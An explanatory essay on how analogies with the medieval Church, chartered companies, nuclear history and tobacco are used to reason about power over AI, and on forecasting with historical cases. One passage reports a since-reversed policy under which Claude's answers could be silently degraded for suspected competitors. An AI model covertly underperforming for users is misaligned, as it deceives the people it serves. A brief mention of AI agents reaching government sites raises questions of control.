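# Using religious and institutional history to reason about who holds power over AI

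## What a historical comparison claims about power over AI

A small number of companies build the strongest artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and governments are still working out how far to control them. Writers often compare these companies with institutions that once held unusual power, most commonly the medieval Church and the East India Company, and draw conclusions about who will end up in charge of AI and what might restrain them. These comparisons range in length from a single word to a whole book.

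Some writers compare AI companies to religious authorities. ashioyajotham (2026), in *AI Priesthood vs AI Pluralism*, applied the word "priesthood" to Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, and described how "a lab becomes a priesthood" once its staff believe that the technology is too dangerous for wide distribution. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, wrote of tech "prophets" who say that only they can keep humanity safe from what they are building. UCT's *AI & The New Faculty of Divinity*, an unsigned essay on a University of Cape Town site, draws on the most history of the three. It compares the medieval Church, which kept scripture from ordinary believers on the grounds that direct reading leads to heresy and damnation, with AI companies, which keep their strongest systems from the public on the grounds that open release is dangerous. In the essay's account,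 the public pays the gatekeeper in both cases.

### The argument in four steps

The priesthood claim sounds like a single observation, but anyone who uses it to say something about the future is making four claims:

1. In the past, an arrangement X came before an outcome Y. (The medieval clergy controlled access to scripture, and the Church kept its authority and income for centuries.)
2. A mechanism M led from X to Y. (Believers who feared for their souls accepted the clergy as go-betweens and paid for them.)
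3. The present has an arrangement X′ that resembles X, and M is at work in it. (AI companies control access to the strongest models, and people who fear a catastrophe accept the companies as go-betweens.)
4. So an outcome Y′, resembling Y, will probably follow. (The companies will keep their authority and income for a long time.)

The fourth step is a reconstruction, because the UCT essay makes no forecast and ends with a call to understand the machines and use them. In this kind of writing, the author often describes a resemblance and leaves the reader to infer the prediction.

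Textbook versions of the argument are shorter. Ghilani, Luminet and Klein (2022) set one out in *When History Seems to Repeat Itself*: situation X led to outcome Y, today's situation resembles X, and therefore a similar outcome will follow. They add that the resemblance must extend to the causes, so X must be related to Y as today's situation is to its own outcome. Stating the cause as a separate premise makes it harder to skip. Their experiments show why this matters. Some participants read that harsh treatment of Germany in the Versailles Treaty of 1919 helped to bring about the Second World War, while others read that appeasement at Munich in 1938 did. The two lessons differ only over what caused the war, yet they recommend opposite policies.

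Criticisms of a comparison are easier to weigh once we know which step they dispute. A historian who points out that printers were selling complete Bibles in German from 1466, half a century before the Reformation, is disputing step 1, or at least its wording. Someone who replies that illiteracy and the price of manuscripts did more than doctrine to keep scripture from the laity accepts the history but disputes step 2. A critic who objects that a dissatisfied customer can switch to a rival AI company, while a medieval villager could hardly switch churches, is disputing step 3. A critic can also accept the first three steps and still dispute step 4, because one past case does not show how often the mechanism produces the outcome, and because something new, such as a law, may block it this time.

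Some popular objections, such as "AI is not a religion," don't challenge any step of the argument. If the mechanism is control of access backed by fear, it can operate without worship. The objection applies only to a version of the argument in which the mechanism depends on religious belief.

Doubts about separate steps also add up. Suppose, for illustration, that a reader gives each of the four steps a probability of 0.8, assuming the earlier steps hold. The probability that all four hold is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.41, although no single step looked weak. This is the probability that the argument gives a sound reason to expect AI companies to keep their power. The probability that they will keep it is a separate question, because they might do so for reasons that have nothing to do with the Church.

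### The parts of a comparison

The *source case* is the past institution or episode that supplies the lesson. The *target* is the present situation to which someone applies it, here the control of advanced AI. Gentner and Smith (2012), in *Analogical Reasoning*, use nearly the same terms, with "base" as another name for the source, and note that the source is typically more familiar than the target. That is doubtful for the medieval Church, because most readers know about as little of it as they do of the inside of an AI company.

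A *mapping* is the list that pairs parts of the source case with parts of the target, such as scripture with the AI model, clergy with the company's staff, and the tithe with the subscription. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) formally defines an analogy as a one-to-one mapping that need not cover everything on either side. The mapping in the UCT essay is not one-to-one, because the priests are first the university's computer science departments and a few paragraphs later the AI companies. These groups have different powers and often different interests, so a conclusion about one does not carry over to the other.

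The *mechanism* is the causal process that, according to the argument, produced the outcome in the source case and is now at work in the target. A *surface similarity* is a likeness in appearance or vocabulary that plays no part in that process. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry discusses an example from the philosopher Thomas Reid, who in 1785 thought it "not unreasonable" to suppose that the other planets have inhabitants because, like the Earth, they orbit the sun, turn on their axes and in several cases have moons. These likenesses were real, but Reid had no reason to think that any of them causes life. Hushed voices in meetings about AI, or the resemblance between the Christian Rapture and the Singularity (a predicted moment when machine intelligence far exceeds ours), are likewise surface similarities in an argument about who controls access. They could matter in an argument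 about why people believe forecasts, because whether a similarity is superficial depends on the mechanism under discussion.

The last element is the *scope condition*, a circumstance that must hold for the mechanism to work. Courts handle these well. In 1932 Britain's House of Lords held a manufacturer liable to a woman who fell ill after drinking ginger beer from a bottle with a dead snail in it, partly because nobody could have examined the contents before they reached her. A later court extended the principle to a firm whose careless repair caused a lift to collapse. But the principle did not help a workman injured by a negligently made crane, because he had been able to examine the crane and knew about the defects, so the scope condition was not met. For the priesthood argument, an obvious scope condition is that people have no other way to reach what is being guarded.

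### Metaphors, precedents and reference classes

*Metaphor* (Flusberg and Matlock, 2026) defines a metaphor as describing or understanding one thing in terms of another. Someone who calls an engineer a priest may only want to convey a tone of voice. An analogy commits its author to more, because the same system of relations has to hold on both sides, whether or not the things related are alike (*Analogy*, Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science). An analogy can therefore be wrong in a way that a metaphor cannot, and writers whose analogies are challenged sometimes fall back on treating them as metaphors. Writers use many analogies and metaphors for AI, and LawAI's literature review, *AI is Like…*, describes the range as "dazzling".

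A legal precedent binds later courts in a way that a historical case cannot bind anyone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning*, common-law courts must follow a precedent even if the earlier court got the law wrong, unless they have the power to overrule it or can distinguish the new facts. An analogy only offers a reason, which can be set aside if it is weak. Parliament's treatment of the East India Company does not bind anyone dealing with OpenAI, although calling it a "precedent" in a newspaper column can make it sound as if it does.

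A reference class is a set of past cases, chosen by a stated rule, that someone uses to estimate how often an outcome occurs. For example, one could take trading companies with their own armies and count what share of them the state eventually took over. This method works without an explanation of why the outcome occurs, but its weakness is that the estimate depends on the rule. "Trading companies" and "companies with armies" may give quite different frequencies. An analogy rests on one case studied closely, so it can provide a reason to expect an outcome to recur but not an estimate of how often.

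### What "power over AI" refers to

The sociologist Max Weber defined power as the probability that an actor will get its way despite resistance. In *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*, Singh and Reuel (2025) adapt a later, related definition and treat power as the ability of a state or an AI company to influence, constrain or enable the other. This suits their aim of showing that states and companies often strengthen each other. It is awkward for historical comparison, because the comparison is supposed to predict who gets their way. Starting with what each party holds is safer, because anyone can check that in both periods. For AI, five holdings matter: computing hardware, the strongest models, the rules that companies train models to follow, users' access, and the state's means of coercion.

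Companies own most of the hardware. Nvidia designs most of the specialised chips, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes them, and a few large American firms own much of the data-centre capacity. Governments still have some control over it. Singh and Reuel point to American export controls on advanced chips bound for China, and to the state-owned electricity grids on which many AI developers rely.

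The strongest models also belong to companies, though their lead is not very large. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports a ranking of 1 September 2026 in which the top four models are closed, meaning that their owners don't release the trained parameters. The next four are open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. The research group Epoch AI puts the average gap between the two kinds at about four months. This matters for the scope condition above, because people can get similar capabilities a few months later without going through the owners of closed models. However, outsiders know less about the leading models than they used to. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) cites a Stanford index of how much developers disclose, on which the score fell from 58 to 40 out of 100 in a year.

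Of the things an AI company controls, the rules for its model's behavior most invite comparisons to priesthood. A company may set out how its model should think and behave in a document, often called a constitution, and use that document in training. Scientific American's *The pope is warning about AI* recounts that around 15 religious thinkers met with Anthropic to discuss how to teach a chatbot to be good. Outsiders can advise in this way, but an invitation to comment does not give them a vote. Pope Leo XIV has objected to this arrangement in general terms. In a passage quoted by Fortune (2026), he wrote that a more moral AI is not enough "if that morality is determined by a ...", and he called for legal frameworks and independent oversight.

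Companies also decide, at least initially, who gets access to their closed models. In mid-2026 Anthropic drew criticism for a policy that could silently degrade Claude's answers when a user appeared to be training a competing system. Anthropic reversed the policy, but Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, thought the reversal missed the point because the company had assumed the decision was its own to make. The American government has begun to take an interest at this stage too. In *AI #179 Part 2*, thezvi reports that the White House sent OpenAI, Anthropic and Google a draft framework for testing their most advanced models, which is officially voluntary but which thezvi considers mandatory in practice.

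States still hold the power to coerce. No AI company has an army, a police force or the right to tax, and governments can fine the companies, break them up or ban their products. But governments that have these powers may not use them. The European Union's AI Act is law, whereas the commitment that AI executives signed at the White House on 29 September 2026 is "morally binding". According to *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026), that commitment leaves audits to the companies' own boards and names no public authority to receive reports or impose sanctions.

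An inventory like this records who owns a model but not whether the owner controls it. Görgen also notes OpenAI's confirmation that its AI agents, programs that act on their own over many steps, had accessed websites of the US Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission. A comparison with the Church has no obvious place for such an event, because scripture does not act on its own.

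### Three source cases in outline

The medieval Latin Church, the Christian church of western and central Europe under the pope in Rome, sharply expanded its claims over kings from the 1070s. In 1076 Pope Gregory VII excommunicated the German king Henry IV in a quarrel over who appointed bishops. Third Bit's *Big Tech as the Medieval Church* (2026), a blog post that cites the historian R.W. Southern, lists the powers that matter for comparisons. The Church levied a tithe of roughly a tenth of what each household produced, tried clergy in its own courts, and kept the records of births, marriages and deaths. It could excommunicate a person, which cut them off from the sacraments and in many places from the law courts. It could also place a whole territory under interdict, suspending services for everyone there, as Pope Innocent III did to England from 1208 to 1214. It relied heavily on lay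 rulers for physical force, and it was divided between 1378 and 1417, when two and then three rival popes claimed the office.

The Reformation was the sixteenth-century break-up of that church. Martin Luther, a German friar and professor, published his theses against the sale of indulgences (remissions of the penalties for sin) in 1517, some sixty years after the first printed Bible. Pope Leo X excommunicated him in 1521, but the ruler of Saxony sheltered him, and Luther published a German New Testament in 1522. In England, Parliament recognised Henry VIII as head of the national church in 1534. The Peace of Augsburg let most German princes choose between Lutheranism and Catholicism for their territories in 1555. Kings, princes and city councils gained much of the authority and property that the papacy lost, while ordinary readers of the new Bibles gained less.

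Chartered trading companies were businesses with a state-granted monopoly on trade with part of the world, often with permission to build forts and wage war there. England's East India Company received its charter in 1600 and its Dutch rival in 1602. Some chartered companies became company-states, which governed and taxed as well as traded. The English company won the Battle of Plassey in 1757 and gained the right to collect Bengal's revenues in 1765. By the nineteenth century, as Singh and Reuel note, it had a private army and a structure of government. Parliament tightened its control in stages, passing a first regulating act in 1773, setting up a supervisory board in 1784, abolishing the company's monopoly on trade with India in 1813 and ending its commercial business in 1833. The Crown took over the government of India in 1858, after a rebellion that began among the company's own soldiers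 in 1857.

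## Deciding what the comparison is for

Someone who compares AI companies with the medieval Church may want to predict what the companies will do, or may only want a word for what they are already doing. Predicting takes far more evidence than describing. Settling the aim first prevents needless argument, because a historian's correction can invalidate the prediction even when the word still fits. People use these comparisons mostly in five ways.

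| Use | Example | What the author has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Supplying a concept | Describing rivalry over AI as "deterrence", a term from nuclear strategy | The concept has a definition that does not depend on the source case, and the target meets it |
| Warning of a failure | Arguing that secrecy about AI will not hold, because Soviet spies got into the American atomic bomb project | The cause of the failure is also at work in the target |
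| Widening the options | Pointing out that the United States once proposed international control of nuclear materials | People seriously proposed it or tried it |
| Forecasting | Predicting that states will take over AI companies, because Britain took over the East India Company | The mechanism, its scope conditions, and how often the outcome followed across several cases |
| Persuading | Calling AI researchers priests | The claim holds up without the comparison |

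Only forecasting needs all four steps of the argument from a past arrangement to a future outcome. Authors often go wrong by gathering enough evidence for one use of a comparison and then drawing a conclusion that belongs to another use.

### Concepts and options

The first three uses come from research on AI and nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI. Hatz, a peace and conflict researcher at Uppsala University, searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for articles and reports in English, then checked their reference lists for more. The review includes works that are mainly about AI risk or governance and draw explicitly on the nuclear domain. It leaves out those that discuss the analogy without engaging with a nuclear case or theory, make no recommendation for AI,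 or only propose extending existing treaties to AI weapons.

Under these rules, the review would probably have excluded a work that studied the analogy and concluded only that people should drop it. Its 43 works are therefore good evidence of how researchers use the nuclear analogy but weak evidence of how often it helps them.

Critics of the analogy say that nuclear weapons and AI are too different. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military hardware that states developed, while AI is software with uses across the economy, and private companies lead its development. Hatz accepts all of this but replies that copying a nuclear policy would require close similarity, while using the analogy to supply concepts, warn of failures and widen the options does not.

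One use of a comparison is to borrow a concept. In one of the works under review, Hendrycks and colleagues adapted mutual assured destruction, the Cold War idea that neither superpower would strike first because the other could still strike back. In their version, "mutual assured AI malfunction", a state holds back from a bid for superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) because its rivals could sabotage the data centres it needs. AI does not have to resemble a bomb for this to make sense, and the comparison helps show where the logic changes. A nuclear power can retaliate after an attack, but a saboteur has to discover the rival's project and act before it succeeds.

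Stafford and colleagues built a formal model of a technology race, combining the dilemmas of nuclear rivals with features of patent races. In the model, spending on safety can raise the overall risk because it encourages developers to deploy immature systems sooner. Anyone can assess that result by examining the model's assumptions, without knowing Cold War history. Concepts borrowed from history can also fit AI poorly. The scholars in the review tend to reject "arms race" as a description of AI competition as a whole, though they accept it for military AI.

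A historical comparison needs the least evidence when it is used to widen the options people consider. In the 1940s the physicist Niels Bohr appealed to Churchill and Roosevelt for international control of atomic energy. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan to the United Nations. The plan would have given an international body control of the raw materials and a monopoly on dangerous nuclear work. Although it failed, governments discussed it seriously, so this one case is enough to answer someone who says that no great power would ever consider giving up such a technology.

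Several authors in the review make a larger claim, that a transformative technology can briefly make radical proposals politically possible. Applied to AI, that is a forecast, and it needs a mechanism. In 1945 the mechanism was presumably the shock of Hiroshima, but other authors in the review note that no comparable event has produced agreement about the risks of AI.

### Warnings and the mechanism behind them

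Hatz's finding needs the most care when history is used as a warning. The Baruch Plan is one of the main examples. Boudreaux and colleagues say the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to cement American nuclear dominance, and they conclude that rivals will not accept an AI agreement that locks in one country's lead. Zaidi and Dafoe give more causes, including Cold War tension, excessive secrecy, American domestic politics and concerns about sovereignty. If sovereignty was decisive and the Soviet government would have refused foreign control on any terms, a perfectly even-handed AI agreement could fail in the same way. Negotiators therefore can't act on the warning until they decide what caused the failure, because the cause determines whether they should offer fairer terms or ask for less intrusive controls.

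Soviet spies got through the security of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb. The philosopher Toby Ord concludes from this that AI developers should not put off safety research until just before they build a very powerful system, because the key ideas would leak, rivals would stay close behind and little time would remain. His argument assumes that ideas leak from AI companies too, and that rivals are held back by a lack of ideas. If they lack chips instead, a leak helps them less. The gap of about four months between the best closed and open-weight models suggests that rivals do stay close, but they may be making the same discoveries independently. In that case Ord's advice is still good, but the leaks from the Manhattan Project are not the reason to follow it.

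In Hatz's best example, the lesson does come from the difference between the two technologies, as Hatz says. Many people have proposed an AI equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, and most of the works that examine the idea stress how much harder it is to monitor software than uranium. This lesson still depends on a causal claim, that nuclear inspection works because the material is physical and detectable. Once that claim is stated, others can dispute what follows from it. Baker, also in the review, argues that inspectors could track AI chips, which are physical too. Sastry and colleagues favour controls on chips but concede that chips are harder to detect than radioactive material, and that the release of a trained model has no direct nuclear parallel.

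A warning can survive any number of differences between the source case and the target, provided that none of them affects the mechanism. A warning that something will fail again requires the cause of the old failure to be present now, while a warning that something that worked before will fail this time requires a cause of the old success to be missing. Hatz rightly allows that these uses benefit from "some minimal commonality", but this understates the requirement, because even a small commonality has to concern the mechanism.

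One advantage of warnings over forecasts is that they can be useful at a much lower probability. Suppose a precaution costs $1 and would reliably prevent a loss of $10. It is worth taking whenever the probability of the loss is above one in ten. If the probability were one in five, a forecaster who predicted the loss would usually be wrong, but someone who took the precaution every time would save money on average. The advantage shrinks as the precaution becomes more expensive, and precautions can also do harm. Zaidi and Dafoe argue that secrecy, which the early nuclear scientists saw as a safeguard, can harm an organisation's deliberation and the trust that cooperation needs.

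### Persuasion, and the case against analogies

An analogy can influence policy without anyone defending it as an argument. Matthijs Maas's literature review for LawAI describes five stages at which this happens, starting with invention. In the early 2000s, by one account, the phrase "computer on wheels" helped keep engineers interested in electric cars after General Motors cancelled its own. The next stage is academic study, where the similarity between software code and legal text attracted legal scholars. Analogies then affect which problems reach the political agenda. Campaigners who stressed the visceral injuries from blinding lasers and landmines did better than those who later campaigned against "killer robots".

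At the fourth stage, when officials are choosing policy tools, calling AI a "product" makes product-safety law look like the natural answer, although that law may miss risks that arise while a model is still in development. The last stage involves legislators and courts. Artists suing the makers of image generators have called the systems "collage tools" that store compressed copies of their work, which suggests copyright infringement. Some defenders instead compare the systems to an art inspector who takes every possible measurement of a picture, which suggests fair use. These examples show where an analogy can have an effect, but experiments are needed to measure how large the effect is.

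Maas also lists 55 analogies for AI, among them a brain, an alien, a slave, a weapon, a pollutant and the new electricity. These describe the technology, whereas "priesthood" and "company-state" describe the firms that own it. The difference matters for questions of power because someone can think of AI as electricity without having a view about who should own the technology.

The collage analogy can be wrong, because it includes a factual claim about what the systems store, and so can any forecast. Maas writes that an analogy cannot, in some sense, be wrong, only more or less suitable for a purpose, which is too lenient a standard for these cases.

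In *Against most, but not all, AI risk analogies* (2024), Matthew Barnett, who writes about the future of AI, complains that people choose analogies selectively and mistake them for arguments. Barnett thinks a vivid comparison gives the impression of a specific, credible model of AI where none exists. One example compares training an AI to raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee, which is charming when young but may attack you as an adult. Barnett asks why nobody chose a golden retriever. The chimpanzee comparison does show that careful upbringing *could* fail to make a creature safe, but it gives no reason to think that this is likely for AI. Barnett wants detailed arguments about AI itself to support that claim.

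Commenters on the post replied that nobody, including Barnett, can do without analogies. The post later described future AIs as "born directly into our society" and filling human-shaped roles, and one commenter read this as an unstated comparison with children. The commenter argued that an open analogy is better because everyone can see and attack its assumptions. Barnett answered that the passage was deliberately evocative and that the post had marked it as a picture, not an argument. Another commenter suggested, as a compromise, using analogies to find ideas worth investigating but never to prove them.

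The commenters are right that a stated comparison is easier to challenge than a hidden one, but naming the source case exposes fewer assumptions than they suggest. "AI is like a chimpanzee" leaves open whether the relevant feature is strength, wildness or a short childhood. The post *analogy bank for ai safety* illustrates the usual form of argument with cigarettes: governments regulate cigarettes, AI is sufficiently similar in the relevant ways, so governments should regulate AI. The whole dispute is about what those "relevant ways" are. An author exposes these assumptions only by writing out the mapping and the mechanism, which also supplies much of the detailed argument that Barnett asks for.

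Barnett's golden retriever also offers a way to check institutional comparisons, such as by replacing priests with pharmacists. Both control access to something dangerous, justify this by the public's safety and earn a living from it. If a reader finds AI companies sinister as priests but acceptable as pharmacists, much of the alarm came from the word "priest". The state also licenses pharmacists and can strike them off, and that difference deserves its own argument.

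### Two comparisons in *Magnifica Humanitas*

*Magnifica Humanitas*, Pope Leo XIV's encyclical (a letter setting out Church teaching) on AI, makes two very different comparisons. One is biblical. A summary from the Vatican's Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development, which deals with social questions, presents a choice between letting technology and progress alone guide civilisation and treating them as instruments serving human dignity. The Pope illustrates this choice with the Tower of Babel and the rebuilding of Jerusalem.

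These images supply a concept, and they persuade. Both are building projects, so they draw attention to the purpose of building rather than to whether people should build at all. This doesn't depend on whether the tower existed, so archaeological evidence could not refute it. For the same reason, Babel cannot support a forecast. In Genesis, the project fails because God confuses the builders' language, and no one designing AI policy can treat that as a way AI projects might fail.

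The other comparison is historical. The Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) records that the Pope signed the letter on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's encyclical on the condition of workers. The date fits Leo XIV's remarks to the cardinals just after the election of May 2025, when he said that Leo XIII had answered the first industrial revolution and that the Church now had to answer another one, which included AI.

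This appeal needs almost no evidence if its purpose is to widen the options. A pope took a position on industrial labour in 1891, so a pope can take one on AI. The appeal also persuades, because it lends *Magnifica Humanitas* the reputation of *Rerum Novarum*, which admirers have called "the workers' charter". But someone might also argue that because *Rerum Novarum* brought about better labour laws, *Magnifica Humanitas* will bring about better AI laws, or that Catholics should campaign for them in the same way. That is a forecast, and it depends on what the older letter did.

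The letter would have to have caused the changes in labour law, but much of the change came first. Trade unions existed in Britain long before 1891, as *The Myth of Rerum Novarum* (2012) points out, and Germany had introduced compulsory sickness insurance in 1883. According to *The Reception of Leo XIII's Labor Encyclical in America, 1891–1919*, Catholics in France and Germany had already been organising for social reform for a generation. Government action also influenced the letter. In 1890 the German emperor called a conference in Berlin on protecting workers and invited the Pope, which *The Myth of Rerum Novarum* counts among the things that spurred Leo XIII to publish. A reader whose memories appear in the Irish Jesuits' *A retrospective on Rerum Novarum* was at first unimpressed by the letter because, by the 1900s, English legislation and unions had already secured several of the advantages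 it advocated. The reader later came to think it a masterpiece, but was judging its content rather than its effects.

To credit the letter with the laws, we would also need to show how it led to them. The obvious route is through the Catholic trade unions, but *The Myth of Rerum Novarum* denies that the letter inspired them and says they arose because the Church forbade Catholics to associate with non-Catholics. Drake (2025), in *What Rerum Novarum Did and Did Not Do*, finds a better route in the United States, where the encyclical helped unions win public recognition. The two accounts are compatible, since a letter can make organisations more respectable without having helped create them. But Drake also finds that business leaders used the encyclical's condemnation of socialism to discredit workers' larger demands, and that this partly explains why labour struggled to extend its power beyond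 the workplace. A forecast for *Magnifica Humanitas* would have to include that kind of effect too, since AI companies could quote the parts that suit them.

In the first draft of *Rerum Novarum*, the Jesuit Matteo Liberatore favoured a living wage, enough to support a worker's family, but Cardinal Tommaso Zigliara replaced this with a less generous standard. The letter preferred associations that joined employers and workers, though it also allowed workers to form their own. *The Myth of Rerum Novarum* maintains that both drafters saw the associations' main purpose as devotional. Using the letter as a template for AI would lead to joint bodies of companies and users, whereas Leo XIV has asked for legal frameworks and independent oversight.

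A historian could test the effect on legislation by comparing places with many Catholic voters to otherwise similar places with few, and checking whether labour laws began to advance faster in the former after 1891. A positive result would strongly support step 2 of the argument, but we would still need to check whether the mechanism applies to AI. A government in the 1890s could regulate the factories on its own soil, whereas a few American and Chinese companies now build most of the leading AI models. The mechanism would have to work on the governments of those two countries, or on others whose markets the companies cannot afford to lose.

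This is a problem only for someone who cites 1891 as evidence that an encyclical will bring about independent oversight. The Pope can still make his case for that oversight on present-day grounds.

### The California report's disclaimer

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written by researchers advising the state's governor, uses history with more explicit limits. It studies the early internet, the tobacco industry and the oil industry. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful, but their public campaigns stressed uncertainty. "Doubt is our product," one executive wrote. Oil companies did much the same with climate change. ExxonMobil's scientists modelled future warming with an accuracy of 63 to 83 per cent, while the company publicly called such projections speculative. The report concludes that governments should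 require AI developers to disclose what they know about risks and should have independent experts check those disclosures.

Bommasani and colleagues say they are not suggesting that AI companies share the motives of tobacco and oil companies, or that AI development will follow the same course or incentives. They note that many AI companies have called for transparency and published safety frameworks. They also point out that governments can regulate tobacco fairly well within their borders, while computing crosses borders, and that people can decline to smoke but cannot opt out of AI's effects on society. Alongside the failures, they include three cases where they think regulation worked: pesticides, building codes and seat belts.

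The comparison is a warning, and a warning needs a shared mechanism, so the disclaimer goes slightly too far. Tobacco companies knew more than the public did and profited from keeping it that way. If AI companies had no comparable incentive, we could learn nothing about them from the tobacco case. Elsewhere the same authors rely on this point when they observe that companies need a return on investment and that policy has to keep them in line with the public's goals. They can fairly disclaim any accusation of bad faith, because their proposal does not need one. Independent checking is a relatively small burden on an honest company and catches a dishonest one, so it can be worth having even if concealment is unlikely.

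The 2024 edition of the Stanford disclosure index gives present-day evidence for half of the mechanism, that outsiders lack information. Companies scored an average of 31 per cent for disclosing measures to reduce risk and 15 per cent for disclosing the effects of their models once in use. These scores don't show that the companies are hiding bad news.

Governments were slow to act on outside evidence about both oil and tobacco. Independent academics had already reached the same climate projections as the oil companies, and independent studies linked smoking to lung cancer in the early 1950s, more than a decade before the first American warning label. This is a harder problem for the proposal by Bommasani and colleagues, who believe that outside assessment could have led to better policy on oil and climate. They concede that transparency alone is not enough, and their account of tobacco also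 describes how weak federal rules overrode stronger action by the states. That would support different advice for AI, which is to protect the power of individual states to regulate it.

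## Choosing the historical cases

To forecast what governments will do about AI companies, a writer needs to know how often past rulers took power away from similar institutions. Most people estimate this from the institutions they happen to remember.

### Why famous cases mislead

When a situation is too complicated to think through, people tend to judge an outcome likely if they can easily recall a similar one. Green and Armstrong (2004), in *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, take this idea from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman and give the example that people now expect wars to end badly because the American withdrawal from Vietnam is so easy to recall. But an event that everyone remembers was probably unusual, so it is a poor guide to what usually happens.

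Dramatic losses of institutional power are also better remembered than quiet ones. Henry VIII's closure of the English monasteries left ruins all over the country and is widely taught in schools. Few people other than medievalists have heard that the Crown took over the English priories belonging to French abbeys in 1414. Institutions that kept their power are even easier to overlook. Nobody seems to compare AI companies with Trinity House, a corporation of mariners that Henry VIII chartered in 1514 and that still runs the lighthouses of England and Wales.

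Some invented numbers show how large the error can be. Suppose rulers moved against 100 powerful institutions and 30 fell. A general reader has heard of half the institutions that fell but only one in twenty of those that survived. That reader can name 15 that fell and three or four that survived, and will conclude that about 80 per cent of such institutions fall, when the true figure is 30 per cent.

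The remedy is to start from a base rate, which is how often the outcome happens across the relevant cases. IGCC's *Revenge of the Experts*, a piece on predicting wars, gives the example of a doctor whose patient looks pale, a possible sign of trouble. A good doctor starts with how often patients of similar age, blood pressure and medical history suffer the feared event, and then takes the paleness into account.

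### Choosing cases by their outcome

Studying only institutions that fell is an unreliable way to learn why powerful institutions fall. *How the cases you choose affect the answers you get* (Geddes 1990) explains the problem with an example. Scholars had looked at developing countries with fast-growing economies, noticed that their governments repressed organised labour, and inferred that repression helped growth. They had not checked whether governments in slow-growing countries repressed labour just as much. Geddes retested the arguments of three well-known studies on cases chosen without regard to the outcome, and each time the conclusion changed.

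A historian who studies only institutions that fell can easily find a false pattern. Suppose that 80 per cent of all powerful institutions lend money to their rulers, and that lending has no effect on whether they fall. If the historian picks five fallen institutions, the chance that all five were lenders is about one in three (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). If the historian checks ten such traits, each independently present in 80 per cent of all institutions, the chance that all five share at least one of them rises to about 98 per cent, even though none of the traits affects whether an institution falls.

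To find out whether lending is dangerous, the historian has to compare the share of lenders that fell with the share of non-lenders that fell. Such a comparison can support a theory as well as undermine it. Geddes criticised Theda Skocpol's work on social revolutions, which treated foreign threats to a state as one of the causes. Geddes's wider sample included threatened states that had no revolution. But Sekhon (2004), in *Quality Meets Quantity*, points out that Geddes's data support Skocpol if the claim is only that threats make revolution more likely. Sekhon still agrees with Geddes about the design of Skocpol's study, because Skocpol had not supplied the data needed to compare the rates of revolution in threatened and unthreatened states.

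The political scientists Collier and Mahoney warn in *Insights and Pitfalls* (1996) that drawing cases at random may create as many problems as it solves in small studies. If 20 of 100 bodies fell and a researcher draws five at random, there is nearly a one-in-three chance that none of the five fell. For a small study, it is better to write down a rule for what counts as a case and then include every body one can find that meets it, whatever happened to it.

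### Structured analogies

Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong, who study forecasting, designed a procedure that makes it harder to choose a case to suit a conclusion. Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, divide the work between experts and an administrator:

1. The administrator writes a short description of the situation and sets out its possible outcomes.
2. The administrator recruits people who are likely to know of similar situations.
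3. Each expert lists as many similar past cases as possible and records how each one ended, matching it to one of the possible outcomes.
4. Each expert notes the similarities and differences and gives every case a similarity rating.
5. The administrator derives the forecast with a rule fixed in advance, such as taking the outcome of the case with the highest rating.

The last step keeps the experts from explaining away a case whose outcome they dislike, but they can still rate that case low because they already know how it ended.

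Green and Armstrong tested the procedure on eight real conflicts, which they disguised or chose for their obscurity. These included a nurses' strike, a hostile takeover bid, artists demanding public money, and two countries preparing for war. For each conflict, participants chose from three to six possible decisions, so guessing would have been right 28 per cent of the time on average. Experts who relied on their own judgement were right in 32 per cent of their forecasts, and students in 29 per cent. Experts who used structured analogies were right in 46 per cent, and working together did not improve their accuracy. Those who could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one were right in 60 per cent.

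The results for unaided judgement should worry anyone inclined to trust a confident historical parallel. Audiences that Green and Armstrong surveyed before giving talks expected experts to be right 45 per cent of the time. Specialists with at least five years' experience in conflict management were right 29 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent for those with less. According to INFORMS's *Don’t Trust Experts’ Forecasts, O.R. Study Says* (2007), a press release from the society that published the study, experts were right on 28 per cent of the forecasts they felt sure of and 41 per cent of those they doubted.

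The 60 per cent figure needs care because nobody assigned experts to that group at random. They may have been better forecasters or faced easier conflicts. Unaided experts got the telecoms takeover wrong every time and the nurses' dispute right 73 per cent of the time, so a group that happened to know a lot about nurses' strikes would score well with any method. But INFORMS also reports that experience of similar conflicts made no difference to experts who used unaided judgement, which suggests the procedure did help experienced people use what they knew. A form of role play cut forecasting errors by 47 per cent, more than the 39 per cent that analogies achieved when experts had at least two.

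A later test gave weaker support. Nikolopoulos, Litsa and colleagues (2014), in *Relative performance of methods for forecasting Special Events*, recruited 55 experts to forecast the results of two government policies in an EU country, a laptop subsidy for students and internet-safety training for parents. Twenty used unaided judgement. Another twenty first recalled and rated similar cases, but then made the final forecasts themselves instead of leaving that to an administrator. Over five questions, the experts who used analogies had an average error 8.4 per cent lower than those who used unaided judgement.

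All of that advantage came from one question, about how many weeks it would take half of the students to join the scheme. On the other four questions, the average error was about 65 per cent without analogies and 72 per cent with them. Five experts who met in a restaurant and pooled their analogies did best, with an error 54 per cent lower than that of unaided judgement. This conflicts with Green and Armstrong's finding on collaboration, but the result comes from only one group, which met on one evening.

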